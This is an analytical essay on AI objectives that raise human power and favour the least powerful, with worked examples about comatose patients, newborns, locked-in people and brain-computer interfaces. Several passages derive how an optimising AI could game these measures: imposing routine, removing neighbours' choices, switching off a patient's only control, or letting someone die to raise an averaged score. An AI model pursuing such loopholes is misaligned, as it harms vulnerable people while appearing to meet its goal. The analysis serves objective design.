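# People whose power cannot be raised, and AI objectives that put the least powerful first

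## The problem and the ideas it rests on

A human-power objective is a goal, given to an AI system by its designer, of protecting and increasing people's power, meaning how much each person can choose what happens. Some versions put the people with the least power first. Suppose a designer takes that priority literally and instructs a system to raise the power of the least powerful person, who is in a coma. The patient cannot choose anything, and nothing the system can do would change that. Does the instruction still determine how the system should treat everyone else, or does it lead the system to make expensive and nearly hopeless efforts to help the patient while other people go without help they could have used?

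One reason to want a human-power objective is that AI might leave people with less control over their own lives. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers the first large-scale evidence that ordinary conversations with AI assistants have a real potential to do this. Another reason is that a system that widens people's options does not have to work out what they want. Heitzig and Potham (2026) argue in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that predictions of human goals are unavoidably uncertain.

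The idea already works in practice for a single user. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train a coding assistant. A language model estimates how predictable the next stretch of a program is, and the assistant learns to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a trial, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often.

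When an AI system's actions affect many people rather than a single user, the question arises of whose power comes first. Heitzig and Potham address this case. They point out that all three main families of ethical theory (those based on consequences, duties and virtues) can support a duty to empower others, especially people with little power. Their own formula is smooth and gives these people extra weight, but not absolute priority. The designer sets a number that determines how much extra weight they get. As that number increases, the formula approaches absolute priority, the extreme at which a coma patient poses the most obvious problem.

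### Power in bits

Heitzig and Potham measure people's power in bits. A person who can bring about any one of *k* outcomes for sure has log₂ *k* bits of power. Someone with two such outcomes has 1 bit, someone with eight has 3, and someone with 1,024 has 10. If the same outcome follows whatever a person does, *k* is 1 and the person has 0 bits.

The logarithm lets separate choices add up. A person who can pick one of four meals (2 bits) and, independently, one of eight destinations (3 bits) can bring about 32 combinations, which is 5 bits. But each further bit doubles the number of outcomes, so equal steps in bits are very unequal steps in outcomes. A 2-bit increase from 1 bit to 3 takes a person from two outcomes to eight, while a 4-bit increase from 10 bits to 14 takes a person from 1,024 outcomes to 16,384.

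A person who drops from 1 bit to 0, the bottom of the scale, loses their last choice. Heitzig and Potham (2025) made protecting this "last" bit an explicit design aim in an earlier version of the proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*.

The scale measures only control, so a patient with 0 bits may be warm, free of pain and with people who love them, while a person with 10 bits may be miserable. It covers outcomes that a person might conceivably want, regardless of what they actually want. Someone with firm wishes but no means of acting on any of them also has 0 bits.

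People can seldom be certain of reaching an outcome, and in the published formulas, an outcome that a person can reach only some of the time counts as less than one. Power can therefore take fractional values. A person with 0.01 bits of power has the equivalent of about 1.007 outcomes, barely more than one.

### Maximin and leximin

Maximin ranks outcomes only by the level of the worst-off person. *Who are the least advantaged?* (Tungodden and Vallentyne, 2006) illustrates rules of this kind with lists of numbers, one for each person's level of benefit. Maximin ranks (2, 3, 4) above (1, 99, 99) because the lowest level is 2 in the first and 1 in the second, and the two 99s don't affect the ranking. It ranks (2, 4, 9) and (2, 3, 3) as equally good because the lowest level in both is 2.

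In *Rawls versus Bentham*, the economist Amartya Sen (1974) observed that maximin compares how well off people are but ignores the size of their gains and losses. Utilitarianism, which adds up everybody's welfare, counts gains and losses without regard to who was badly off to begin with. Sen thought that a sensible judgement about distribution normally uses both kinds of information. A designer who measures power in bits has both, but adopting maximin means discarding the size of gains and losses.

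Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second worst-off when the worst-off are level, then the third, and so on upward, so it ranks (2, 4, 9) above (2, 3, 3). The philosopher John Rawls states this rule in *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971) as the "lexical difference principle", and cites an earlier book by Sen in a footnote. In *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen*, Gilardone (2011) traces the name "leximin" to an article that Sen published in 1976.

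The lexical rule was an afterthought to Rawls's main proposal, the difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only where they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. To state that principle simply, Rawls assumed that people's prospects are "close-knit", meaning that nobody's prospects can rise or fall without changing everybody else's. He added the lexical rule in case this assumption failed and some change benefited the best-off but left the least advantaged where they were. But he thought the rule "unlikely to be relevant" in practice, because whenever better-off people could gain a good deal, there would surely be some way to help the worse-off too.

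That is a reasonable assumption for income. Rawls's own example compares entrepreneurs with unskilled labourers, and a government has many ways to move money from the first group to the second. Power over one's own life is harder to transfer, and nobody can give a comatose patient some of another person's choices. Someone designing an objective about human power should therefore expect to constantly meet the situation that Rawls set aside as a curiosity.

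Rawls would not have recognised the AI objective as his difference principle. He applied the principle to the basic institutions of a society and measured advantage by an index of primary goods, such as income, wealth and opportunities. He also disliked the name "maximin" for it, since economists already used that word for a rule of choice under uncertainty. Shenoy and Martin (1983) stress in *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice* that the principle applies only after equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity are secure. A maximin objective on its own does not require these protections first.

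Rawls meant the least advantaged to be a group, perhaps everyone with less than half the median income and wealth, whose members' gains and losses could offset one another. Tungodden and Vallentyne quote him saying that the parties who agree to the principle do not think of the least advantaged as "literally the worst off individual". One person stuck at zero would lower the group's average, but other members' gains could still raise it. Most later writers discuss the individual version, and the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Harsanyi objected to it. A programmer who wrote "maximise the minimum" into an AI system would also get the individual version, so a failure of that instruction would not by itself refute Rawls.

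### The floor group and two suspected failures

The floor group consists of people whose measured power is near zero and whose power the system cannot raise. A prisoner in solitary confinement may have almost no power, but a system that can get someone to open the door should not count the prisoner in the floor group.

The people most likely to belong to the floor group are newborns, dying people, and people with very severe cognitive impairments. A newborn can cry to bring adults, but has hardly any say over what they do next. That changes over the years with ordinary care, so newborns belong to the group only if the designer looks at power over a short period. Many dying people keep real choices until close to the end, such as who is in the room or whether to take more pain relief, and then lose them with no time left for anyone to restore them. People with very severe cognitive impairments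 may have almost no power for decades, though how little they have and how fixed their position is will vary from person to person.

Membership in the floor group depends on how the designer measures power and on what the system can do. It is not a judgement of a person's worth, and it can change quickly, for example if someone gets a new communication device. A system that looks after six office workers may never have anyone in this group, but a system whose objective covers a large population, such as a country's, almost always will, because someone is always being born and someone is always close to death.

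A floor effect is any distortion that a floor group causes in an objective. There are two obvious candidates. The first is that the objective gives every available action the same score and so cannot guide a choice. If the score is the power of the least powerful person, and that power is zero whatever the system does, then feeding a city and starving it get the same score.

In the second case, the objective leads the system to choose strange and costly interventions. Suppose there is a remote chance of giving the coma patient a trace of control, for instance by wiring a lamp to respond to a faint muscle twitch. Under absolute priority, that trace outranks anything the system might do for people who already have more control, however much it costs. The same reasoning could favour prolonging a death by several days for a slim chance that the person could make one last choice.

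These two failures occur under slightly different conditions. The objective scores every action the same when no action can change the power of the least powerful person. The system puts heavy resources into helping that person only when a small improvement is possible, or when it wrongly predicts one. The same patient could lead to either failure, depending on the hospital's equipment and how the system estimates small effects.

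### Four people and five options

We can check these suspicions by arithmetic in a small example. Ana, an unresponsive hospital patient, has 0 bits of power. Ben has 1 bit; he can answer yes or no with his eyes and can control nothing else. Cleo has 6 bits, enough to choose among 64 outcomes, and Dan has 10, enough to choose among 1,024. The numbers for real lives would be much larger, but small ones keep the sums easy to follow. An AI system must pick one of five options, and the table gives each person's power under each option.

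| Option | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Help Ben | 0 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Help Dan | 0 | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| Strip Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiny Gain | 0.01 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Under Keep, the system leaves everyone as they are. Under Help Ben, it takes Ben from two outcomes to eight, perhaps through a better communication device, without making anyone else worse off. Under Help Dan, it gives Dan, who already has the most power, another 4 bits. Dan's gain is twice Ben's in bits and far larger in outcomes (15,360 extra against six).

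Strip Everyone leaves each of the four with a single fixed outcome. Nobody would propose it, but the example includes it because an objective that scores it the same as Keep would be worthless as a guide and dangerous in a capable system.

Under the Tiny Gain intervention, the system diverts money and time from Cleo and Dan into equipment that lets Ana very slightly influence what happens in her room. Cleo and Dan each lose 3 bits, or seven of every eight outcomes they could have brought about. Ben's position does not change. In total, Cleo and Dan lose 6 bits and Ana gains a hundredth of a bit, a ratio of 600 to 1.

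The example assumes that the system knows all these figures exactly and that each option is certain to lead to its row. It also assumes that the same four people stay alive. Tungodden and Vallentyne fix the population in their analysis too, because they consider the alternative much more complex. Fixing it here also avoids a problem separate from the one that Ana's presence creates. If the objective covered only the living, her death would raise the lowest figure in the Keep row from 0 to 1.

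Whether Ana belongs to the floor group depends on which options the system has. With only the first four, she is the group's sole member, because none of them raises her power. Once Tiny Gain is available, she strictly speaking leaves the group, because that option raises her power by a hundredth of a bit. A designer should therefore run the example twice, with the first four options for a patient whose power nobody can raise, and with all five for a patient whose power the system can raise only slightly and to the detriment of others.

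## Choosing a measure of power, and how each measure can be raised without giving anyone control

Ana may have 0 bits of power, 0.01 or some other figure, depending on the formula. The rule that *k* certain outcomes make log₂ *k* bits covers the easy cases, but it gives no figure for a person whose actions work only some of the time, or for someone who moves without choosing anything. Three published measures handle these cases differently. Each can rise without anyone gaining control, and an AI system tasked with raising it would have a reason to find ways to do this.

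People in the floor group are the most exposed to false increases. The easiest way to raise most people's scores is to give them something to choose, but for a person who cannot choose, false increases may be the only ones possible.

### Channel capacity

In information theory, the capacity of a channel is the most information, in bits, that the received signal can carry about the signal sent. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed treating an agent's actions as the signal sent and its later sensations as the signal received. The capacity of that channel then measures how much control the agent has over what it perceives.

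Calculating capacity starts with an assumption about how often the agent performs each of its possible actions. The mutual information between action and sensation is the average amount that someone would learn about the action from seeing only the resulting sensation. Capacity is the highest mutual information that any choice of frequencies can give. Eight actions with eight distinct results give a capacity of 3 bits, and ten actions with the same result give 0. If a patient's twitch is supposed to control a lamp, and the lamp responds correctly 56% of the time and does the opposite the other 44%, the capacity is about 0.01 bits, which is the size of Ana's gain under Tiny Gain.

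The measure is zero when the agent has no control over what it senses. Control whose effects the agent never perceives doesn't count. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result, directly or indirectly, this ability adds nothing to the measure.

The calculation also assumes that the agent could perform any sequence of actions. Klyubin and colleagues ask the reader to imagine an agent with "free will" (their quotation marks), and their formula searches over every way such an agent might act. This assumption is harmless for the simple simulated creatures in their experiments, but it's a large one to make about a newborn. Control also counts towards capacity whether or not it is useful. Klyubin and colleagues describe an agent living in total darkness that can produce a flash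 visible to its own eyes. A process that maximised capacity would preserve both the eyes and the flash.

### Counting options

Economists who wanted to compare people's freedom started from the list of options open to each person. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that counting the options is the only way to rank such lists that satisfies three plausible-looking axioms. They called this rule the "naive principle".

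The first axiom is that all lists with a single option offer equal freedom. The second is that adding a second option to a single one increases freedom. The third is that adding the same new option to two lists, or removing a shared option from both, does not change their relative ranking. All two-option lists therefore tie, because they can be built by adding options to one-option lists, which tie. Repeating this step shows that all lists of equal length tie and that longer lists rank above shorter ones. Taking the base-2 logarithm of the number of options expresses the ranking in bits, with one option at 0.

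Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, loosened the axioms one at a time and found that the equal ranking of one-option lists mattered most. If the second axiom requires only that an extra option never reduces freedom, the two possible rankings are counting options and treating all lists as tied. An AI objective built on the second ranking would give every list the same score. Weakening the third axiom as well, so that it covers adding options but not removing them, also allows rankings that count options up to some cap and ignore any beyond it.

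In Ana's case, the crucial axiom means that a warm, quiet room and a cold, noisy one are equally good if she can choose nothing in either. Sen objected that freedom cannot be separated from what people prefer, since being able only to walk home is surely better than being able only to hop home on one leg. Someone who wants to measure only control can accept the tie and protect comfort by other means. The second axiom is harder to accept because, as Foster points out, it makes a two-option list better than a one-option list whatever the extra option is like. A patient's score therefore rises from 0 to 1 bit as soon as somebody lists a second option as available, even if nobody would want it or this patient has no way of taking it up.

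### Goal attainment

Heitzig and Potham object that channel capacity has no clear connection with achieving goals. Their measure starts from a large set of goals that a person might conceivably have. Each goal is a set of states of the world, and the person attains it when the world enters one of those states. To apply the measure, the AI system needs a model of how the person would act if they had each goal.

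For every goal, the measure first assigns a number *C* between 0 and 1. If the goal is already attained, *C* is 1. Otherwise it is the probability that the person will attain it, multiplied by a discount factor γ (slightly below 1) for each time step that this takes. With γ = 0.99, a goal that the person is certain to attain in three steps has a *C* of 0.97, and one that depends on a coin toss at the next step has 0.495. The person's power in bits is then

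*I* = log₂ Σ *C*^ζ

where the sum runs over all the possible goals.

The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how strongly the measure favors reliable outcomes. Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2, which squares each *C*. Ignoring the discount, a half chance counts as a quarter. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has a sum of 2, or 1 bit. A person who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has a sum of four quarters, which is 1, or 0 bits.

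They argue for the value 2 mainly by comparing three situations, each with *k* possible outcomes. Full control scores log₂ *k* and a single fixed outcome scores 0, as in the simple rule. If the person has no influence and chance picks among all *k* outcomes with equal probability, the score with ζ = 2 is −log₂ *k*. This makes the scale symmetrical around 0, with complete control at one end and pure chance at the other.

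In the goal-attainment measure, unpredictability lowers a person's score even if they could have done nothing with a predictable world. Channel capacity leaves this out, since it is 0 for every person without influence, however unpredictable their world is.

### What changed between the two papers

The three situations come from both versions of the proposal, but the bottom of the scale has changed. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham required only that every possible course of events fulfil at least one goal. This keeps the sum above zero, so its logarithm exists, but the sum can be very small. A person with no influence over 1,024 equally likely outcomes has a sum of 1/1,024 and a score of minus 10 bits. In that version, someone whose future is settled scores 0, and someone whose future is uncertain and who cannot influence it scores below 0. The supplement gives a person in a coma a score of exactly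 0, assuming that this person can attain a single goal, staying alive.

The August 2026 paper adds an axiom called coverage, or G1, which requires every state of the world to belong to at least one goal. At least one goal is therefore always attained and has a *C* of 1, so the sum can't fall below 1 or the score below 0. Heitzig and Potham had called the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary" in 2025, but here they derive it from seven axioms about individual power. These axioms also require ζ to be greater than 1.

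Heitzig and Potham do not apply the coverage axiom throughout the paper. The appendix still contains the case that scores minus log₂ *k*, and they assume in a proof about combining several people's power that an individual's score can be any real number. They acknowledge in a footnote that their comparison with channel capacity breaks G1 "for this exercise". The symmetry argument for ζ = 2 also conflicts with G1, which rules out the negative half of that scale. They have other arguments for 2, chiefly that it gives neat formulas. But a designer who adopts the 2026 axioms should treat the value as an open choice, and the choice matters a good deal for people at the floor.

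### Wiring a newborn's movements

The worked examples from here on are derivations made here from the published formulas, and neither paper contains them.

Imagine a crib with a motion sensor that can tell eight of a newborn's movements apart and plays a different sound for each. The newborn hears the sounds but doesn't yet move in order to produce a particular one. Assume the eight movements are equally frequent.

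The channel capacity is 3 bits, because the movements cause the sounds, the newborn perceives them, and the formula assumes an ability to choose that the newborn lacks. By this measure, a few cheap electronic parts have raised the newborn's power from zero to that of someone choosing freely among eight outcomes.

This calculation of the 2026 measure covers one step ahead, with γ = 0.99 and ζ = 2, and treats each single state of the world as one possible goal. The present state contributes 1 to the sum. Each of the eight sounds has a 1/8 chance of coming next, whichever one the newborn might want, so each has a *C* of 0.99/8, or about 0.124. The squares of these eight values add up to about 0.12, which brings the sum to about 1.12 and gives a score of log₂ 1.12, or about 0.17 bits. If the crib plays the same sound every time, the only possible next state has a *C* of 0.99, so the sum is about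 1.98 and the score is about 0.99 bits.

| Situation | Channel capacity | 2026 measure |
|---|---|---|
| The same sound every time | 0 | 0.99 |
| Eight sounds, picked at random by the crib | 0 | 0.17 |
| Eight sounds, set off by undirected movements | 3 | 0.17 |
| Eight sounds, which the child can choose among | 3 | 3.14 |

The 2026 measure handles the wiring well because it treats undirected movements as chance and gives a high score only when the child can choose. Heitzig and Potham prove that for a fully rational person their measure with ζ = 1 is never lower than channel capacity, and they note that this fails for people who are less than fully rational. Newborns are far from fully rational, so the proof does not cover them.

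But this protection depends on how the system models the newborn's behaviour. If the system wrongly models the newborn as an older child who knows which kick makes which sound, the measure comes to 3.14 bits for the same crib. Heitzig and Potham warn that flawed training could produce "convenient" models like this, particularly of human behaviour, and so lead to wishful thinking.

The top row of the table is a different kind of problem. A newborn who hears one unchanging sound has no control at all and scores almost six times as much as a newborn who hears eight. (The 0.99 also shows that a single fixed outcome need not score 0 in the 2026 version. With single states as goals, the present and the certain next state both count as attainable.)

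Replacing the eight sounds with one would do a newborn little harm, but a similar change could harm Ana. If she twitches on purpose, the lamp that obeys her twitch 56% of the time gives her a score of about 0.69 bits with ζ = 2, compared with 0.58 for a lamp that switches at random and 0.99 for a lamp that is always on. A system that followed the measure would therefore leave the lamp on, taking away the only thing she can influence. The switch would have to work at least 71% of the time to score as well as the lamp that is always on, and first attempts at communicating with an unresponsive patient may well fall short of that.

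### Freezing a passive person's surroundings

The reward for predictability grows when the system looks further ahead. In appendix E.2 of the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham offer a version of the measure that makes every state of the world a possible goal, so there is no list of goals for a designer to draw up or for anyone to manipulate. This version has a convenient recursive form. With ζ = 2, the sum for the present state equals 1 plus a term for each possible next state, which is that state's own sum multiplied by γ² and by the square of the probability of reaching it.

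By this measure, a wholly passive person whose life the system models for 20 more steps scores about 4.1 bits if everything that will happen is certain. Each step then has one possible state, and the contributions of 1, 0.98, 0.96 and so on add up to about 17.3. If a coin flip decides between two continuations at every step, the score is only about 1.0. The number of possible states doubles each time, but the square of the probability of reaching any one of them falls to a quarter of its previous value. Each step therefore contributes about half as much in total as the one before, and the sum stays just below 2.

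The system can raise this person's score by about 3.1 bits by stopping the coin flips, even though the person controls nothing before or after. In a care home, that might mean serving the same meals at the same hours and allowing no unannounced visitors. Some patients would be glad of the calm, and a good carer might arrange it for that reason. But the score would rise just as much for someone who loves surprises.

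Heitzig and Potham had a good reason to reward reliability. People who can act are better able to plan when they know what their actions will lead to, so a system that removes uncertainty for them extends their control. That reason doesn't apply to a passive person, who makes no plans, but the measure still rewards reliability in their case. Where real choice is possible, it also scores far higher than routine. A person who makes one reliable two-way choice at each of the 20 steps scores about 20 bits, so for most people a system would do better to offer choices than to impose routine. In the floor group, the system has no choices to offer and can only impose routine.

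Other people's freedom is one source of the uncertainty. The states in this version are states of the whole world, and the measure averages other people's behaviour over all the goals they might have. If the patient in the next bed freely makes a two-way choice at every step, those choices are treated as coin flips in the calculation for the passive person. Removing these choices raises the passive person's score from 1.0 to 4.1 and lowers the neighbour's from about 20 to 4.1. Maximin would count this as an improvement, because the lowest score has gone up. Heitzig and Potham say they did not investigate how people influence one another's power, and this example is a reason to do so before anyone uses the measure on a group.

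The score also depends on how the designer divides up time. Splitting the same period into 40 shorter steps, with the same overall discount, raises the passive person's score in the predictable world from 4.1 to about 5.1 bits, though the world is the same. Extending the person's life to 40 steps of the original length raises the score from 4.1 to about 4.8 bits, so more time without any control counts as more power.

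In the 2025 version, the gain from predictability can be very large. The system tries to keep low a total made up of one term per person. Each term is the sum over that person's goals, with the whole sum raised to the power −ξ. Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1. In the earlier example of a person with no influence over 1,024 equally likely outcomes, the sum is 1/1,024, so the term is 1,024. If the system makes one of those outcomes certain, both become 1.

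Someone with 1 bit of power contributes a term of 1/2, which rises to 1 if they lose their last choice. Cutting the passive person's term by 1,023 therefore outweighs taking the last choice from 2,045 other people. The 2025 paper's protection of the last bit does not prevent this, because its proof assumes that the person who gains starts with at least 1 bit. Coverage makes the incentive to freeze the passive person's surroundings much weaker but does not remove it. For the same 1,024 outcomes, with single states as goals and one step ahead, freezing them cuts the person's term under the 2026 measure only from about 1.0 to 0.5.

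In both papers, this incentive comes from the exponent. With ζ = 1, the probabilities are summed without being squared. Since they always add up to 1, a passive person scores the same in the coin-flip world as in the predictable one (about 4.25 bits over 20 steps). Ana's unreliable lamp now scores 1.08, above the 0.99 of a lamp that is always on. But the designer loses the preference for reliable options. A choice between two coin tosses counts as much as a choice between two certainties, which violates one of the 2026 axioms. The measure would also still rise with every extra step a person lives.

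### Which failure each measure invites

Measuring power by channel capacity gives the system a reason to build expensive devices. Nearly every living person makes some movement that a sensor can detect, even if only breathing, and the system can link that movement to something the person perceives. If the least powerful have absolute priority, each additional movement that the sensor can distinguish would count for more than any help for people with more power. The objective becomes flat only when the system can find no movement to detect, or no sense through which the person could notice a result.

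Counting options usually produces a flat objective. The count has no values between one option and two, so help that falls short of a complete second option leaves the patient at 0. But the count is easy to inflate if the system can influence which options are listed. If the system recorded both meals as available, two menus on the bedside table of someone who can't respond to either would count as a full bit.

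With the goal-attainment measure at ζ = 2, a flat objective is unlikely, because a passive person's life nearly always contains some uncertainty that the system can remove. The danger is that the objective steadily favors routine and confinement and is biased against unreliable devices. The measure can also hide the floor group from the designer. If a patient's score climbs from 1.0 to 4.1, the system appears to have helped, and the patient would no longer belong to the floor group, because the group is defined by measured power.

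### Counting only what the person causes

An obvious objection is that none of these examples should count as raising someone's power. Power should include only what the person brings about, and the person does not cause the quiet ward or the random sound.

Taken literally, this leads back to channel capacity, which is already causal in that it measures how actions affect sensations. The newborn's kicks do cause the sounds, but they aren't connected with anything the newborn wants, so the reply has to require that outcomes follow from the person's choices.

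One way to make that precise is to measure the channel from goals to outcomes. In the model, we assign the person each possible goal in turn and measure how much we could then learn about the goal from the outcome. For the newborn in the crib, the measure is 0 bits, because the sounds would be the same whatever the goal. It is also 0 for the passive person, in both the predictable world and the coin-flip world. Ana's lamp gives her 0.01 bits if she twitches on purpose, and a lamp that is always on gives her none. This version gives the right answer for every example in this section.

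But it also means that a person's score is stuck at zero if none of their goals makes any difference to what happens. Nothing the system does to the surroundings can change that score, so a maximin objective is flat again. The false increases had hidden this problem, and a designer who removes them needs another way to make the objective respond to everyone else.

The repaired measure also relies even more heavily on the model of behaviour. For a newborn or an unresponsive patient, nobody can look up what the person would do if they wanted a particular thing. Suppose the model assumes that the newborn produces the intended sound half the time, with the errors spread evenly over the other seven sounds. The repaired measure then shows about 0.6 bits of power the newborn does not have. The opposite error would be worse for Ana, because if the model treats her deliberate twitches as reflexes,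 the system has no reason to keep the lamp.

A further objection concerns what other people do for someone. Pettit (2001) reports that the philosopher G. A. Cohen accused Sen of holding an "athletic" picture of the person, in which life is valuable only to the extent that people actively choose most of it. Cohen thought that this overestimated the place of freedom and activity in well-being. Pettit agrees that the criticism would be damaging if it described Sen's view accurately. Whether or not it does, it applies to an objective that scores only what people cause. A nurse who turns an unconscious patient every few hours to prevent bedsores adds nothing to such a score, and neither does a parent who feeds a baby before it cries, except through whatever power the child may gain later. If the system is to protect this kind of care for its own sake, it needs some instruction besides the measure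 of power.

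## Finding out who really cannot be helped to more power

Anyone who claims that a person's power cannot be raised should say which actions they considered and over what period. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man paralysed by ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. A brain implant turns his attempted speech into text. For the first nine months after the operation, a research assistant had to oversee every session, and the man used the implant two to four times a week for an average of 3.7 hours. Then a change to the study's permit allowed his carers to connect the equipment, and his average rose to 9.5 hours a day. An AI system that could only improve the software could not have made that change, and might have concluded that his power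 could not be raised any further.

The choice of period matters most for newborns.

### Newborns: the present moment or a whole life

A newborn's momentary power, meaning how much they can choose right now, is close to 0 bits, but their lifetime power, which also includes future years, may be high. The order in which an objective adds things up determines which of the two it depends on.

The main version of Heitzig and Potham's objective combines everyone's power at each moment and then combines the moments. Each newborn enters the total with power near zero, and by the time that child can make choices, other newborns have arrived. The formula in Appendix E.1 of the 2026 paper instead combines each person's power over time and then combines the people, and the weight on a person's future can depend on their life expectancy. Heitzig and Potham prefer the first order for mostly practical reasons.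 It measures humanity's present power, which helps in reasoning about the balance between generations or between people and AI, and it suits reinforcement learning. They note that welfare philosophers more often favour the reverse.

The formula as printed doesn't produce the reverse order, which seems to be the answer for newborns. In the simplest settings, the future is certain, there is no discounting, and the formula's two other parameters (η and ρ) equal 1. Each year at *I* bits then adds 2^−*I* to a sum, and the person's score is minus the base-2 logarithm of that sum. A year at 0 bits adds 1, and a year at 10 bits adds 1/1,024.

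A newborn who has one year at 0 bits and then 79 years at 10 bits has a sum of about 1.08 and a score of −0.11. A dying person with one remaining year at 0 bits has a sum of 1 and a score of 0, so the newborn ranks lower. Other parameter values cannot rank the newborn above the dying person, because the first year alone brings the sum to 1 and later years can only add to it. Nobody who has 0 bits now can score above 0.

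The newborn's score at least depends on what the system does. It would fall to −1.8 if the 79 later years had only 5 bits each, so the system has a reason to look after the child's future. But it would rise to 0 if the child died after the first year, so an early death counts as a slight improvement.

Dividing the sum by the number of years the person lives, before taking the logarithm, raises the newborn to 6.2 bits and leaves the dying person at 0. The newborn's score is well below 10 because the formula weights bad years heavily. This repair also has a flaw, which shows up for an adult who can expect 40 years at 10 bits and then 5 frail years at 2 bits.

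| Person | As printed | Averaged over years lived | Averaged over 80 years, counting years after death as 0 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn: 1 year at 0 bits, 79 at 10 | −0.11 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Dying person: 1 year at 0 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adult: 40 years at 10 bits, 5 at 2 | −0.37 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| The same adult, dying before the last 5 years | 4.7 | 10 | 1.0 |

If power is averaged over the years lived, the adult's score almost doubles when they die before the frail years begin. An AI system with that objective would have a reason to let them die. Averaging over the same 80 years for everyone, with years after death counted as 0 bits, removes this reason and still distinguishes the newborn from the dying person. A designer who wants to measure lifetime power should use something like the last column.

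Even then, the newborn's place depends on a forecast. A baby who will die within days stays at the floor no matter how the designer averages, and so does a healthy baby if the system wrongly predicts that it will die that soon.

### Unresponsive patients: who can follow a command

Doctors can be unsure whether a brain-injured patient is currently aware. They usually check by asking the patient to do something, such as move a hand, and watching for a response. A patient who understands the request but cannot move will fail this test.

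*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) was the first large systematic study of such patients. Staff at six centres gave 353 adults a standard bedside examination. Within a week of it, they also gave each patient a mental task, such as imagining playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, while recording brain activity with a scanner (functional MRI), electrodes on the scalp (EEG), or both. They then used software to check for a sustained change in that activity.

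Of the 241 patients who followed no command at the bedside, 60 (25%) followed one on the scan or the EEG. Among the 140 diagnosed with coma or vegetative state, 28 (20%) did. The rate was 36% for patients with traumatic injuries and 9% for those whose brains had lost oxygen, typically after a cardiac arrest.

The other 112 patients could follow commands or speak at the bedside, yet the scan and EEG tasks detected only 43 of them (38%). The tasks require several minutes of concentration, which may be harder than squeezing a hand once. Bodien and colleagues therefore think 25% may be an underestimate.

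That figure is also hard to generalize. The detection rate ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another, and the long-term patients had all survived their injuries and reached a specialist hospital. The study excluded anyone with an earlier neurological or psychiatric disease, so its results don't cover people with advanced dementia or severe impairments from birth.

Two years later, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, looked for the opposite mistake. They rebuilt ten published methods for finding hidden command-following in EEG and ran them on recordings of patients who had been given no command, so any positive result was false. Seven methods flagged 0% to 7% of patients, but the other three flagged 14%, 22% and 23%. In patients comatose after a cardiac arrest, the same three flagged 12%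 to 27%.

One of the three, a comparison of brain-wave frequencies published in 2011, is among the methods that Bodien and colleagues' centres tested on healthy volunteers before using them on patients. Some of the 60 patients they identified may therefore be false positives. The centres also seem to have missed many patients who could follow commands, because their detection rate was low even in people known to be able to. Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected how the 2011 method estimates random variation. The corrected version flagged only 0.8% of a new group of patients and still detected 93% of sessions in which stroke patients were imagining movements.

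### From following a command to having a choice

A patient in a brain scanner who imagines playing tennis has shown that they can act on purpose, but this gives them no say in what happens to them. Their power will rise only if someone connects the scanner's signal to something the patient might want.

du Bois, Korik and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, tried this with 42 patients over repeated sessions. Fourteen had a diagnosis of unresponsive wakefulness (the newer name for the vegetative state), 17 were minimally conscious, and 11 were locked in, meaning fully aware but almost completely paralysed. The patients learned to imagine moving one limb for "yes" and another for "no". In 74% of them, software could tell the two apart better than chance, and most of these went on to answer questions with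 known answers, such as whether a particular name was theirs. Their accuracy frequently exceeded 70%, the level that the researchers considered usable.

A yes-or-no answer that gets through correctly 70% of the time carries only about 0.12 bits, measured as channel capacity. But if the errors are independent, asking the same question nine times and taking the majority answer raises the accuracy to 90% and the information to about 0.5 bits. That would take around two minutes at the pace of du Bois and colleagues' sessions. A system that allows each patient only a few seconds would therefore put some people in the floor group who could get out of it if they had two minutes to answer.

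The rule for choosing which of these patients went on to training is another of the three that Gorenshtein and colleagues found too lenient. Their version of it passed 22% of patients who had received no command, and 2.3% when they added a check against chance that du Bois and colleagues also report. Admitting too many people to training does little harm, provided nobody takes admission as proof of awareness.

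Control is also becoming possible much sooner after an injury. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (October 2026) described unresponsive patients in intensive care trying to raise and lower the pitch of a tone through EEG electrodes. *Jeder Dritte im scheinbaren Koma steuert einen Computer mit Gedanken* (Lenz, 2026) reports that about one in three succeeded, and that these patients later recovered more often than the others. Jan Claassen, the neurologist who led the work, calls the device "only a first step". Choosing between a high tone and a low one is worth at most 1 bit, but these patients had no choice before.

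### Locked-in people

The gains can be far larger for people whose thinking is intact. *Implanted brain-computer interface functionality during nighttime in late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (2026) points out that ordinary communication aids need a movement the user can reliably control. Not everyone who is locked in has one. Implants read the brain directly. Over nearly two years, the man in Card and colleagues' study used his for more than 3,800 hours at home, produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job. The software chooses from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, so a person who could reliably produce any of them would have about 17 bits of power over the next word alone.

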